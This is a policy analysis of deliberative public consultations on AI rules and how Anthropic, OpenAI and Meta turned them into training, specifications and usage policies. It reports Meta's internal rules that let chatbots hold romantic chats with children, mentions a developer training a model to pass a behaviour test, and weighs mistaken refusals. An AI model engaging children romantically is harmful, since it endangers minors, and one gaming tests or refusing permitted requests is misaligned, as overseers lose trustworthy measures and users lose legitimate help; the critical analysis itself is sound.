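Support for full user control rose by 13 points, while the share of people with no opinion fell by 8.1 points and opposition fell by 5.1, so much of the new support may have come from people who had been undecided. Stanford checked that the wearables forum's panel and control group started out alike, but did not subtract the control group's change from the panel's, so some of the rise might have happened without the forum.

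### How independent the panels are

Agreement among the five panels is weaker evidence if they share organisers. Stanford helped to run every Deliberative Poll in the comparison, and Meta was behind three of the four, counting the Industry-Wide Forum. Global Dialogues is also linked to the forum. The Collective Intelligence Project explains in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it developed that round of Global Dialogues "in close partnership" with the forum, and it also helped to vet the forum's briefing. The Global Dialogues survey's preference for agents that ask first and the forum's preference for final approval therefore support each other less than they seem to.

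Taiwan's poll had a different sponsor and recruitment method, which makes it the most independent of the five. However, its questions overlap least with those of the others.

The shared platform is probably a smaller problem. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, on ordinary video calls with a moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, where participants used audio only, mostly supported this finding. Even so, 20% of American participants in the wearables forum agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. The trials also cannot reveal a slanted briefing, because it would presumably move people in the same direction whether they met in person or online.

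Sponsors can also affect how readers understand a result after the vote. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", within certain limits. CDDRL stresses that participants valued consent and transparency, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without being open about it. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a product team would draw different conclusions from them. Meta also describes the forum as feedback from its own users, while CDDRL describes samples of each country's general population. A reader should check the exact questions and percentages before counting any summary as confirmation.

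### Where countries part

Americans and Indians agreed that users should control what their AI glasses record, but differed on who should make the rules. In public places, Americans preferred to let individuals decide, while Indians slightly preferred the government. At work and school, Americans wanted the institution to decide, while Indians also saw a significant role for government (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*).

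Global Dialogues might have led a company to expect a different result. About a third of its Asian respondents said they generally trusted AI companies, and their confidence in government was lower. In Europe the pattern was reversed. But "Asia" includes very different countries, and people can doubt a government's competence and still think that it, rather than a company, should regulate street cameras. Asking people in the country where a rule will apply is therefore more reliable than using a regional average.

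Another difficulty is that participants can support both of the options they are asked to weigh. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* describes a poll on four topics, one of which was whether platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more. Since 85.3% of participants gave platforms the main responsibility and 85.5% wanted substantial fines, at least 70.8% must have agreed with both. That view is coherent, but it doesn't tell the government which to do first.

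Deliberation slightly weakened support for both, by 3.2 and 4.4 points, according to ministry figures quoted in *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, a Japanese commentary on the poll. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that support for having platforms identify AI-generated content rose by 2.6 points. With 436 people completing both surveys, chance could explain much of these changes, so the high level of support is the more reliable finding.

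Agreement across countries can also come from the way organisers frame the choice. Participants in Meta's 2024 forum and both November 2025 forums preferred culturally tailored AI to standardised AI. Participants in the 2024 forum and the wearables forum also supported AI that responds to emotional cues (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). "Tailored" sounds better than "standardised" almost anywhere, but people might feel differently about a model that gives Indians and Americans different answers to the same political question.

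### What changed between the questions

Some of these consultations can't be used to check the others because they covered different subjects. The 2022 forum was about harassment between people in virtual worlds. The Colorado poll was about predictive algorithms, such as those that score job applicants, not the generative models that usage policies cover. The poll may still help with Anthropic's conditions for hiring and housing, because an applicant harmed by a bad score may not care which kind of software produced it. But a developer would have to argue for that connection, not just cite the poll.

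Meta's 2023 and 2024 forums covered similar subjects, but the countries, the product and the questions about memory all changed between them, so nobody could have said which change caused any difference in support.

One measure stayed nearly the same. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, Stanford combined three questions on whether AI had a positive impact on participants' lives. The two American panels compare as follows:

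| Americans who saw a positive impact | 2023 forum | 2025 wearables forum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberating | 49.8% | 38.2% | −11.6 points |
| After deliberating | 54.4% | 47.2% | −7.2 points |

To judge whether two panels really differ, a reader needs the margin of error on the difference, which is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). For panels of 393 and 319 people it is a little over seven points, before allowing for weighting or group effects. The fall in the initial answers is clearly larger than that, but the fall in the final answers is not. (Stanford's text gives the second fall as 9.7 points, which does not match its own table.)

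The drop in the initial answers may reflect who was on the panels rather than a change in Americans' views of AI. The 2023 panel had an unusually large share of chatbot users, so a more typical panel in 2025 would have been less enthusiastic even if nobody had changed their mind. Organisers could check this by comparing people with similar experience of AI in the two years.

The same data contain a more consistent pattern. In all ten national samples from the three years, participants saw AI's impact more positively after deliberating, by 1.1 to 11.8 points. Meta sponsored all ten, so a favourable briefing is one possible explanation. But members of the Swiss assembly, which Meta did not organise, also came to view AI more favourably. Perhaps people become less wary of a technology after spending several hours learning about it.

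### Whether the common answers can settle a clause

The answers that recur across panels mostly support rules that developers already have. Anthropic makes companies tell customers when they are talking to an AI, and OpenAI requires human review before an agent takes high-stakes actions. The panels give little help with the questions those rules leave open. For instance, no published finding indicates whether a company should have to disclose that its chatbot is built on Claude, as well as that it is an AI.

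Suppose OpenAI wanted to specify when an agent may spend a user's money. It could require approval for every payment, require it only above $100, or let the user set a monthly budget in advance. All three give the user control, and a person who supported final approval in the Industry-Wide Forum could reasonably choose any of them. The company would have to present all three to a panel and explain how often each would lead to interruptions and mistaken purchases.

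The more serious limitation is that user control protects users, while many disputed clauses concern other people. Participants in the wearables forum worried about bystanders who had not agreed to be recorded. Yet the option they liked best leaves the decision to the wearer, who can still choose to film a stranger. Similarly, a landlord who approves Claude's ranking of rental applicants fully controls the software, but that control does nothing for the applicant ranked last. User control also doesn't protect the voters a campaign targets, because the campaign is the user.

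Participants' answers on public places reflect this tension. After deliberating, 67.9% of Americans thought people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public, based on social norms, but 64.5% opposed having no rules, so at least 32.4% held both views. They may have thought of social norms as a kind of rule, or wanted a few legal limits but freedom within them. A developer drafting a clause on covert recording would need to know which they meant.

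The answers the panels share come closest to settling a clause on agents that deal with a user's friends and family. Participants in the 2024 forum were more supportive of agents helping with real-life relationships when the other person knew about it, and participants in the Industry-Wide Forum wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These findings favour a rule that an agent must identify itself when it sends messages on its own. They give less guidance on messages that an agent drafts and the user reads before sending.

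None of the published findings addresses Anthropic's cruelty clause or the targeting of voters. To check a panel's result on clauses like these, a developer could arrange a second panel with a different organiser and sponsor, and give it the same draft rules. With 400 people on each panel, a gap of more than about seven points would be hard to explain by sampling error alone, though weighting and group effects would raise that threshold. If 58% of OpenAI's panel voted to keep the ban on targeting voters and only 45% of the second panel did, the company should find out why before adopting either result.

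## Turning results into policy text and checking that the developer acted

Suppose a second panel confirms the first, and 72% of its members favour the statement "Political campaigns should not use AI to target voters." OpenAI's staff could not paste that sentence unchanged into the usage policy, because an employee deciding whether to close an account would also need definitions of "campaign" and "target", which the vote does not provide.

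### From a percentage to a clause

Whoever drafts the clause has to make several decisions that the panel may never have discussed:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Is it targeting to translate a leaflet into Spanish for one district? |
| Threshold | May a campaign write two versions of a letter, one for homeowners and one for tenants? What about 500 versions? |
| Exception | May an election office send registration advice only to first-time voters? |
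| Region | Does the rule apply in countries where the law already restricts targeting, or where nobody asked the public? |

The 72% may also combine people who want different rules. If 40% of the panel want to ban any use of voter data and another 32% want to ban only the use of sensitive traits such as religion, only a minority supports a total ban.

OpenAI's existing rules on campaigning show how specific the text has to be. They ban individualised or segmented campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they go out, and the ban covers messages to donors and supporters as well as voters. Many people who dislike voter targeting have probably never thought about fundraising emails, and some might accept segmented messages that a human had checked. Drafters who settle these details are therefore also making policy choices.

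Having panel members judge examples as well as principles can help keep the drafters close to the panel's intentions. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and points out that a legal rule gets much of its meaning from the varied cases courts apply it to. Organisers could give members 20 borderline requests and ask which ones the rule should cover. An employee who has not seen the answers would then apply the draft clause to the same requests. If the employee's answers differ from the majority's on six of them, the draft needs more work.

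In the 2023 forum, support for letting people use chatbots for any lawful purpose was about 22 points higher in Brazil than in the United States. A usage policy can handle such regional differences with a separate paragraph for each country. Training a model to behave differently in each country is harder, although a developer can give the model instructions that depend on the user's location.

### Training, filters and account bans

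A developer can enforce the same rule in three main ways, which lead to different mistakes:

| Method | How it would work for voter targeting | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to decline requests to match voters with messages. | A campaign calls its voters "customers", and the model helps. |
| Filter | Separate software blocks requests or replies that appear to involve targeting. | The filter blocks a political scientist who studies targeting. |
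| Account ban | The company looks for suspicious patterns of use and closes accounts. | A volunteer loses an account that she also needs for her job. |

People who support a rule may not support every way of enforcing it. A panel could reasonably want the model to refuse a certain kind of request but oppose closing anyone's account over a first offence. Organisers should therefore ask about penalties separately and tell members roughly how often each enforcement method goes wrong.

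The choice of method also determines which document the developer has to change. Training follows the behaviour specification, while account bans are based on the usage policy. A developer that changes only one document may have carried out only part of the recommendation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each used public input to train a model or revise a specification. Neither used a randomly selected panel that deliberated. Anthropic's participants voted on short statements and OpenAI's ranked chatbot responses, in both cases without discussing them with one another. The projects are still useful examples of how developers turn collected opinions into rule changes.

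### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they used the answers to train a model.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults, aiming to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in a pilot had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The screening made the results easier to use, but it excluded people who knew little about AI. A deliberative panel would have briefed those people instead.

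Participants used a version of the online voting tool Polis and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that one of the removed statements proposed keeping AI away from people with criminal records. That is a rule about who may use a model, so it would belong in a usage policy. The exercise was designed to produce principles for a model's behaviour, so the proposal did not fit.

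#### How the organisers chose the principles

The software divided participants into two groups according to how they voted, with roughly 65% in one and 35% in the other. The organisers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which is the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723.

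Multiplying the two shares protects the smaller group. Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 88% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.686 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.740 and passes, despite having slightly less support overall.

The scores are reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. Each statement received at most 139 votes on average, and the smaller group would have cast about 49 of them. At 85% agreement, 49 votes give a margin of error of ten percentage points. Some statements near the cut-off must therefore have got in or been left out by chance.

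The rule also left out the most contested questions. It excluded one statement putting the common good ahead of individual rights and another putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. Leaving them out is sensible if the aim is to find common ground, but a developer still has to decide what its model does when the two values conflict. A deliberative panel would be most useful on those questions.

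#### What the 75 principles did to the model

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The resulting constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. About half of the ideas overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities.

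Many of the principles are too vague to settle a dispute. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "least scary" or is "more convenient". One principle favours going along with users' questions "without filter", which can conflict with another that forbids advice on unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues did not rank the principles, so they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

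Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI to train two small models that differed only in their constitutions. In this method, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle from the constitution. Many such choices are used to train a preference model, which scores responses, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well.

The researchers compared the two models on several tests. For helpfulness and harmlessness, people chatted with two models at once and picked the better response. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

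| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The public's principles did not make the model less capable. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means people would have preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call that difference barely significant, but Anthropic's own account reports no significant difference. The paper also labels the score "harmfulness" in its table, so the direction of the gap is not completely clear. On a separate test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability.

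Although the public model followed the public's rules, its answers to opinion polls matched those of real Americans slightly less well than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points for every political group. This is probably because the public wanted an impartial chatbot, so the model declined to give an opinion more often.

None of these tests measured whether the model followed the 75 principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows a particular principle. Anthropic also used the same prompts to train both models. It later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. For instance, a principle about asking users to clarify confusing questions has no effect on training if none of the prompts is confusing.

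The two models were experiments, not products. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the project led to one addition to Claude's constitution, a principle on respect for disability rights. Anthropic did act on the results, but this principle is a small part of what the participants proposed.

### OpenAI's comparison of public judgements with the Model Spec

OpenAI started from examples instead of principles. It had already used pilot studies with about 1,000 people to inform the February 2025 revision of its Model Spec, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) covers. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that August, with just over 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

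Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For every prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. OpenAI then gave a reasoning model the Model Spec and had it rank the same responses. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

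It is hard to tell from the 80% figure how strongly the public approves of the Model Spec. If it is a share of response pairs, random guessing would produce 50%. The ranker had also learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people fairly often whatever the Model Spec contained. OpenAI could check this by running the ranker without the document. If agreement were still 75%, the Model Spec would account for little of it.

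OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that people wanted OpenAI's models to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read the comments of a million participants.

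OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals. The company had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, so the public had the most influence over defaults. Nobody showed participants the final proposals to check that they reflected what people meant.

#### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), two summaries of the announcement, list these decisions:

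| Decision | Subject | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | The model may write political content for a broad audience on any subject, including a particular politician or party, if it does not manipulatively exploit a person's or group's characteristics. | The earlier wording was ambiguous. |
| Deferred | Erotica for consenting adults | OpenAI already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and product work on safeguards. |
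| Refused | More political content tailored to particular people or groups | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale. |

The adopted change clarified a policy that already allowed general political persuasion. Many participants wanted two things that OpenAI did not yet permit, and the company deferred one request and refused the other. The list may be incomplete, since OpenAI later referred to several improvements based on the exercise.

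OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the request for tailored political content. Participants had judged one conversation at a time, and a tailored message that looks harmless in a single chat may be dangerous if a campaign sends a million. OpenAI acknowledged that its study did not ask people to consider such effects. A deliberative panel could consider them after hearing from campaign staff and election officials, so OpenAI's reason for refusing is also a reason to put the question to a better-informed group.

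The change to the rules on political content also shows why an outsider should read both the Model Spec and the usage policy. The Model Spec now clearly allows the model to write persuasive text about a candidate, but the usage policy still bars a campaign from using the model to produce emails and social media posts at scale. Someone who read only the Model Spec could overestimate how much freedom the public had won for campaigns.

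#### What has happened since

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after announcing the results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the collective alignment process with improvements to that version, but do not mention the process in the entries for the next three updates, in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026. Those updates dealt mainly with mental health, teenagers and how models handle false premises. The October update also added a section on emotional reliance, which overlaps with what Meta's forum had discussed, but the notes do not attribute it to public input.

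In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment. It also released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that tests whether models follow the Model Spec and covers as many of its statements as possible. A small number of scenarios cannot cover every situation, but Anthropic's experiment lacked this kind of test.

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI then postponed the change. OpenAI's notes on its models up to August 2026 do not mention a launch, though the company might announce a product feature elsewhere.

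### Meta's forum and its private chatbot rules

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum deliberated, but the company had not committed to any particular follow-up. Democracy Technologies, a publication that observed the forum, reported that Meta planned to review the results internally before deciding what to do. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, said that "the commitment is very real". Some participants seemed unsure why Meta was consulting them and what would happen to their answers.

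Meta had therefore promised only to consider the results. To show that the forum changed a rule, Meta would have to publish the rule's old and new wording and explain how the results affected it. General statements that public input shapes its products would not show this.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed some of Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, describes a document of more than 200 pages that Meta's staff were using. The document allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The reporting was part of work that later won a Pulitzer Prize (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen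 Tham of Reuters*).

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were wrong and contradicted company policy, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the revised document. Reuters also reported that the company had kept its rules allowing romantic role-play with adults.

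Later that month, Meta also said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

#### What the comparison can show

About three quarters of the forum's participants wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, so it is tempting to conclude that Meta consulted the public and then ignored it. The evidence supports only part of that story:

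| Claim | How well supported |
|---|---|
| Most forum participants wanted to limit chatbots to friendship. | Documented, for adult volunteers in four countries |
| Meta's rules allowed romantic chat with children. | Documented, and Meta confirmed that the document was authentic |
| Reuters' questions led Meta to remove those passages. | A strong inference from the timing, which Meta confirmed |
| The participants would have opposed those passages. | Very likely, but an inference, because the forum surveyed adults about adult use |
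| Meta disregarded the forum when it wrote its rules. | Not established |

The rule on adults more closely matches what the forum discussed. If Meta still allowed romantic role-play with adults in August 2025, it had not adopted the limit that most participants favoured. But it may have considered the limit and rejected it, perhaps because adults can choose for themselves. Without a published refusal, nobody outside the company can tell whether it did so or neglected the limit.

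Romance with chatbots may also endanger adults. Robert Mahari of Stanford, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), argues that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable, and worries that lawmakers will focus on age checks and neglect adults. Meta could have asked its forum participants about the risk to adults in a follow-up.

Other pressures on the rules are better documented than the forum's influence. Common Dreams quotes a Reuters report in which two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. This account suggests that a forum's advice would have had to compete with pressure from the top of the company, though it does not show that Zuckerberg knew about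 the passages on children.

Two US senators demanded explanations. Ed Markey called it inexplicable that a document reviewed by so many senior staff contained what Meta now called an error. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, complained that Meta had retracted the rules only after they became public, and he told the company to preserve the relevant records. Those records might show whether anyone who wrote or approved the rules had looked at the forum's results.

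### A checklist for outsiders

A journalist or panel member who wants to know whether a developer acted on a consultation can look for five things:

| Check | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dated mandate | The developer published its commitment before the panel met. | The commitment first appears alongside the results. |
| Link from recommendations to clauses | A table gives each recommendation, the vote, and the old and new wording. | The company says that the panel "informed" its thinking. |
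| Published refusals | Every rejected recommendation has a specific reason. | The announcement lists only successes. |
| Tests of behaviour | Outsiders run the same prompts before and after the change. | Only the text has changed. |
| Later reversals | A public log records when and why a clause changed again. | The clause disappears without explanation. |

OpenAI's exercise does fairly well on this list. OpenAI released the participants' responses, gave reasons for rejecting popular requests, and keeps a public log of changes to the Model Spec. The log matters because OpenAI does not write a blog post about every update. The exercise is weakest on the mandate, since OpenAI's account of it mentions no advance commitment about which results the company would accept.

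Anthropic published the votes, the code and all 75 principles, so anyone can trace a principle back to the statements behind it. It told participants that their answers would produce rules for training a chatbot, and it did train one. But it had not committed to using those rules in Claude, and the experiment did not test whether the chatbot followed them.

Meta's case shows the limits of the checklist. The rules that mattered were in a private document, so outsiders could not compare them with the forum's results until Reuters obtained a copy. A developer that wants credit for following a panel has to publish the rules its staff actually apply, as well as a general policy.

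#### Testing whether the model follows the rule

Suppose OpenAI adopts a panel's recommendation that its model should refuse to match voters with campaign messages. A tester could write 200 requests that break the rule and 200 similar requests that it allows, such as summarising research on targeting. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Requests refused | Before the change | After the change |
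|---|---|---|
| 200 prohibited requests | 100 | 180 |
| 200 permitted requests | 4 | 24 |

The rule raised the model's refusal rate for prohibited requests from 50% to 90%, but the model also now refuses 12% of permitted requests, up from 2%. Whether the rule is a success depends on how many mistaken refusals the panel was willing to accept, which is another reason to ask members about enforcement.

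The tester should keep some of the requests secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass the test. Someone also needs to repeat the test when a new model comes out, since later training can undo the change without anyone editing the policy.

Outsiders cannot test account bans in the same way, so the developer would have to publish how many accounts it closed under the clause, how many users appealed and how many got their accounts back. A sharp rise in successful appeals would suggest that the clause, or the software enforcing it, covers more than the panel intended.

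### Are these consultations public relations?

Critics suspect that companies consult the public mainly to look democratic. The companies choose the subject, pay for the process and decide what to do with the answers. Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics of the 2023 forum with Stanford. Canning Malkin, a researcher quoted by Democracy Technologies, argues that whoever sets the agenda limits what a deliberation can achieve before anyone selects the participants. Her example was governments, so the problem is not unique to companies. However, voters can punish a government that ignores its assembly.

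Rose agreed it was fair to ask whether Meta would use the results. He said that a company was a new kind of participant in deliberative democracy, and that more diverse views could only improve its products. The second claim is too strong, because consultation can do harm if it gives a company unearned credit for public support or delays regulation that would have done more.

The organisers of the Anthropic project took this danger more seriously. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) argued that public input is crucial because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate. Yet Huang and colleagues, some of whom work at CIP, warned that their method might distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run. Anthropic also published its mistakes, which a company interested only in good publicity would probably have left out. For example, early versions of the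 models answered "hey" by apologising for being harmful.

OpenAI's announcement is more mixed. In the opening summary, OpenAI says that participants largely agreed with the Model Spec and that it "adopted changes from the disagreements", but omits that it refused or deferred two popular requests. OpenAI is franker in the rest of the announcement, where it lists among the limitations doubts about the legitimacy of a process with so many automated steps.

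Outsiders can't know these companies' motives, but they can ask what each company did that it would not have done anyway. So far, the documented changes of that kind are modest. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights, and OpenAI clarified a rule whose substance it already supported. Neither change seems to have required the company to give up much. Researchers and staff may have learned a good deal from the exercises, but that is different from giving the public influence.

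The accusation would be harder to sustain if a developer adopted a panel's rule after publicly preferring a different one. Democracy Technologies suggested that, as a first step, Meta commit to a specific response before holding another forum.

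## Keeping results representative as users and uses change

A panel's rule can go out of date even if a developer adopts it and enforces it well. The model's users may change, they may use it for different things, experience may change their opinions, or the model may gain abilities that the panel never considered. A developer that misjudges the cause may respond badly, for instance by recruiting a panel of older people when the problem is a new product.

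### How users and uses have changed

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage for themselves. Each month a language model sorts a sample of a million messages from adults by topic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, compares the first month with the latest:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
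|---|---|---|
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 or over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance, including health and tutoring | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

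ChatGPT's users are older than in 2024 and probably include more women. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 exercise on the Model Spec was open only to people who could read English, so repeating it with that requirement could exclude many current users.

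Most of these figures count messages, but a panel represents people. Someone who sends 50 messages a day affects the table 50 times as much as someone who sends one. Independent surveys count each person once. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2025, though that share includes people who tried it once and stopped.

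Changes in use can matter even if the users stay the same. A panel that met in July 2024 and heard that images and other media made up 2% of use might reasonably have spent little time on fake photographs of real people. That share has since more than quadrupled. Anthropic (2026) also found that personal use of Claude rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because more casual users signed up.

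It is harder to show that experience changes people's opinions. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage and found that those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Delegating may have made them optimistic, or optimistic people may delegate more. The sample also left out infrequent users, who may have had worse experiences.

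New abilities can make a result obsolete even faster. In mid-2025 people mostly used Claude by conversing with it. A year later they were increasingly giving it long tasks to carry out as an agent. A developer may be unable to warn a panel about such abilities because it may not know about them itself. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark contrasted AI with cars, whose makers know how fast they go before selling them.

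### Why reweighting an old result can mislead

The cheapest response to a change in users is to keep the panel's answers and reweight them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of adults use a chatbot, and a panel considers a rule allowing adults to role-play romance with it. If 60% of users and 30% of non-users support the rule, total support is 0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 30% = 48%, so the panel rejects it.

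Two years later, 85% of adults use the chatbot. Reweighting gives 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 30%, or 55.5%. A majority now appears to favour the rule, although nobody has been polled again.

The calculation assumes that people adopt the opinions of existing users when they start using the chatbot. If the new users, who make up 25% of adults, instead keep the opinions they held as non-users, support stays at 48% (0.60 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.15 × 30%).

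| | Support among users | Support among non-users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the panel met (60% users) | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Two years later, reweighted (85% users) | 60% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Two years later, if nobody changed their mind | 51% | 30% | 48% |

The last row also matters to a developer whose panel represents only its users. The newcomers lower support among users from 60% to 51%, even though nobody has changed their opinion. The panel's old answers would still show 60% support.

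The developer can find out which assumption is right only by asking the new users. In this example, the rule gains a majority only if more than 38% of them favour it.

In Meta's 2023 chatbot forum, the gap between the views of users and non-users varied by country. The American gap was among the widest, at 20 to 30 points on free use of chatbots, including for romance. The two groups differed much less in Brazil and Germany. Chang and colleagues report that the widest gap in Spain before deliberation was about 15 points, on whether chatbots should be humanlike.

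The gaps usually narrowed a little after deliberation, but there were exceptions. Brazilian users and non-users ended up further apart on whether chatbots may be offensive if users are informed, mainly because non-users became less supportive. A developer that reweights should therefore use the gap measured after deliberation and check it separately for each question.

The American gap may partly reflect age. Before deliberation, Americans under 45 were about 20 to 40 points more favourable than older participants to the same proposals on romance and free use. If chatbot users were also younger on average, some of the difference attributed to experience was a difference between generations. ChatGPT's newer users tend to be older, so their opinions could well stay closer to those of non-users, which makes the flaw in the invented example realistic.

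The forum could also help test whether using a chatbot changes opinions. The share of participants who had tried one rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys, depending on the country. Stanford could compare people who started using one with people who didn't. The control group would give a cleaner test, because its members had not deliberated between the surveys.

Reweighting usually changes the result only slightly. The change in total support equals the change in the share of users multiplied by the gap in support between users and non-users. If the share of users rose by 16 points, as Pew found, and the gap were 20 points, total support would move by 3.2 points, which would matter only in a close vote.

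### How long considered opinions last

A panel's result could also become outdated if its members return to their old opinions. The best-known test of this is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed these voters and a control group of 844 through the 2020 presidential election.

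The two parties had started far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals. Over the weekend they moved closer on 20 of those, in some cases because one party's support shifted by 40 percentage points. To track the changes, Fishkin and colleagues combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months later, the participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started. Their views still differed somewhat from their original ones, but most of that difference disappeared when they were compared with the control group.

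The survey a year later asked about voting, not the policy proposals, although some summaries, including one from PolicyEd, describe the result above as the result after a year. Participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, which lasted even though the policy opinions mostly did not.

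A later Deliberative Poll in the same series, on elections and voting, found more lasting changes in opinion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up surveyed more than 500 participants again after about three months:

| Proposal | Before | After | Three months later | Part of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people released from prison for felonies | 50% | 65% | 58% | About half |
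| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | Just over half |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 57% | 64% | 64% | All |
| Make each state's chief electoral officer non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | All |

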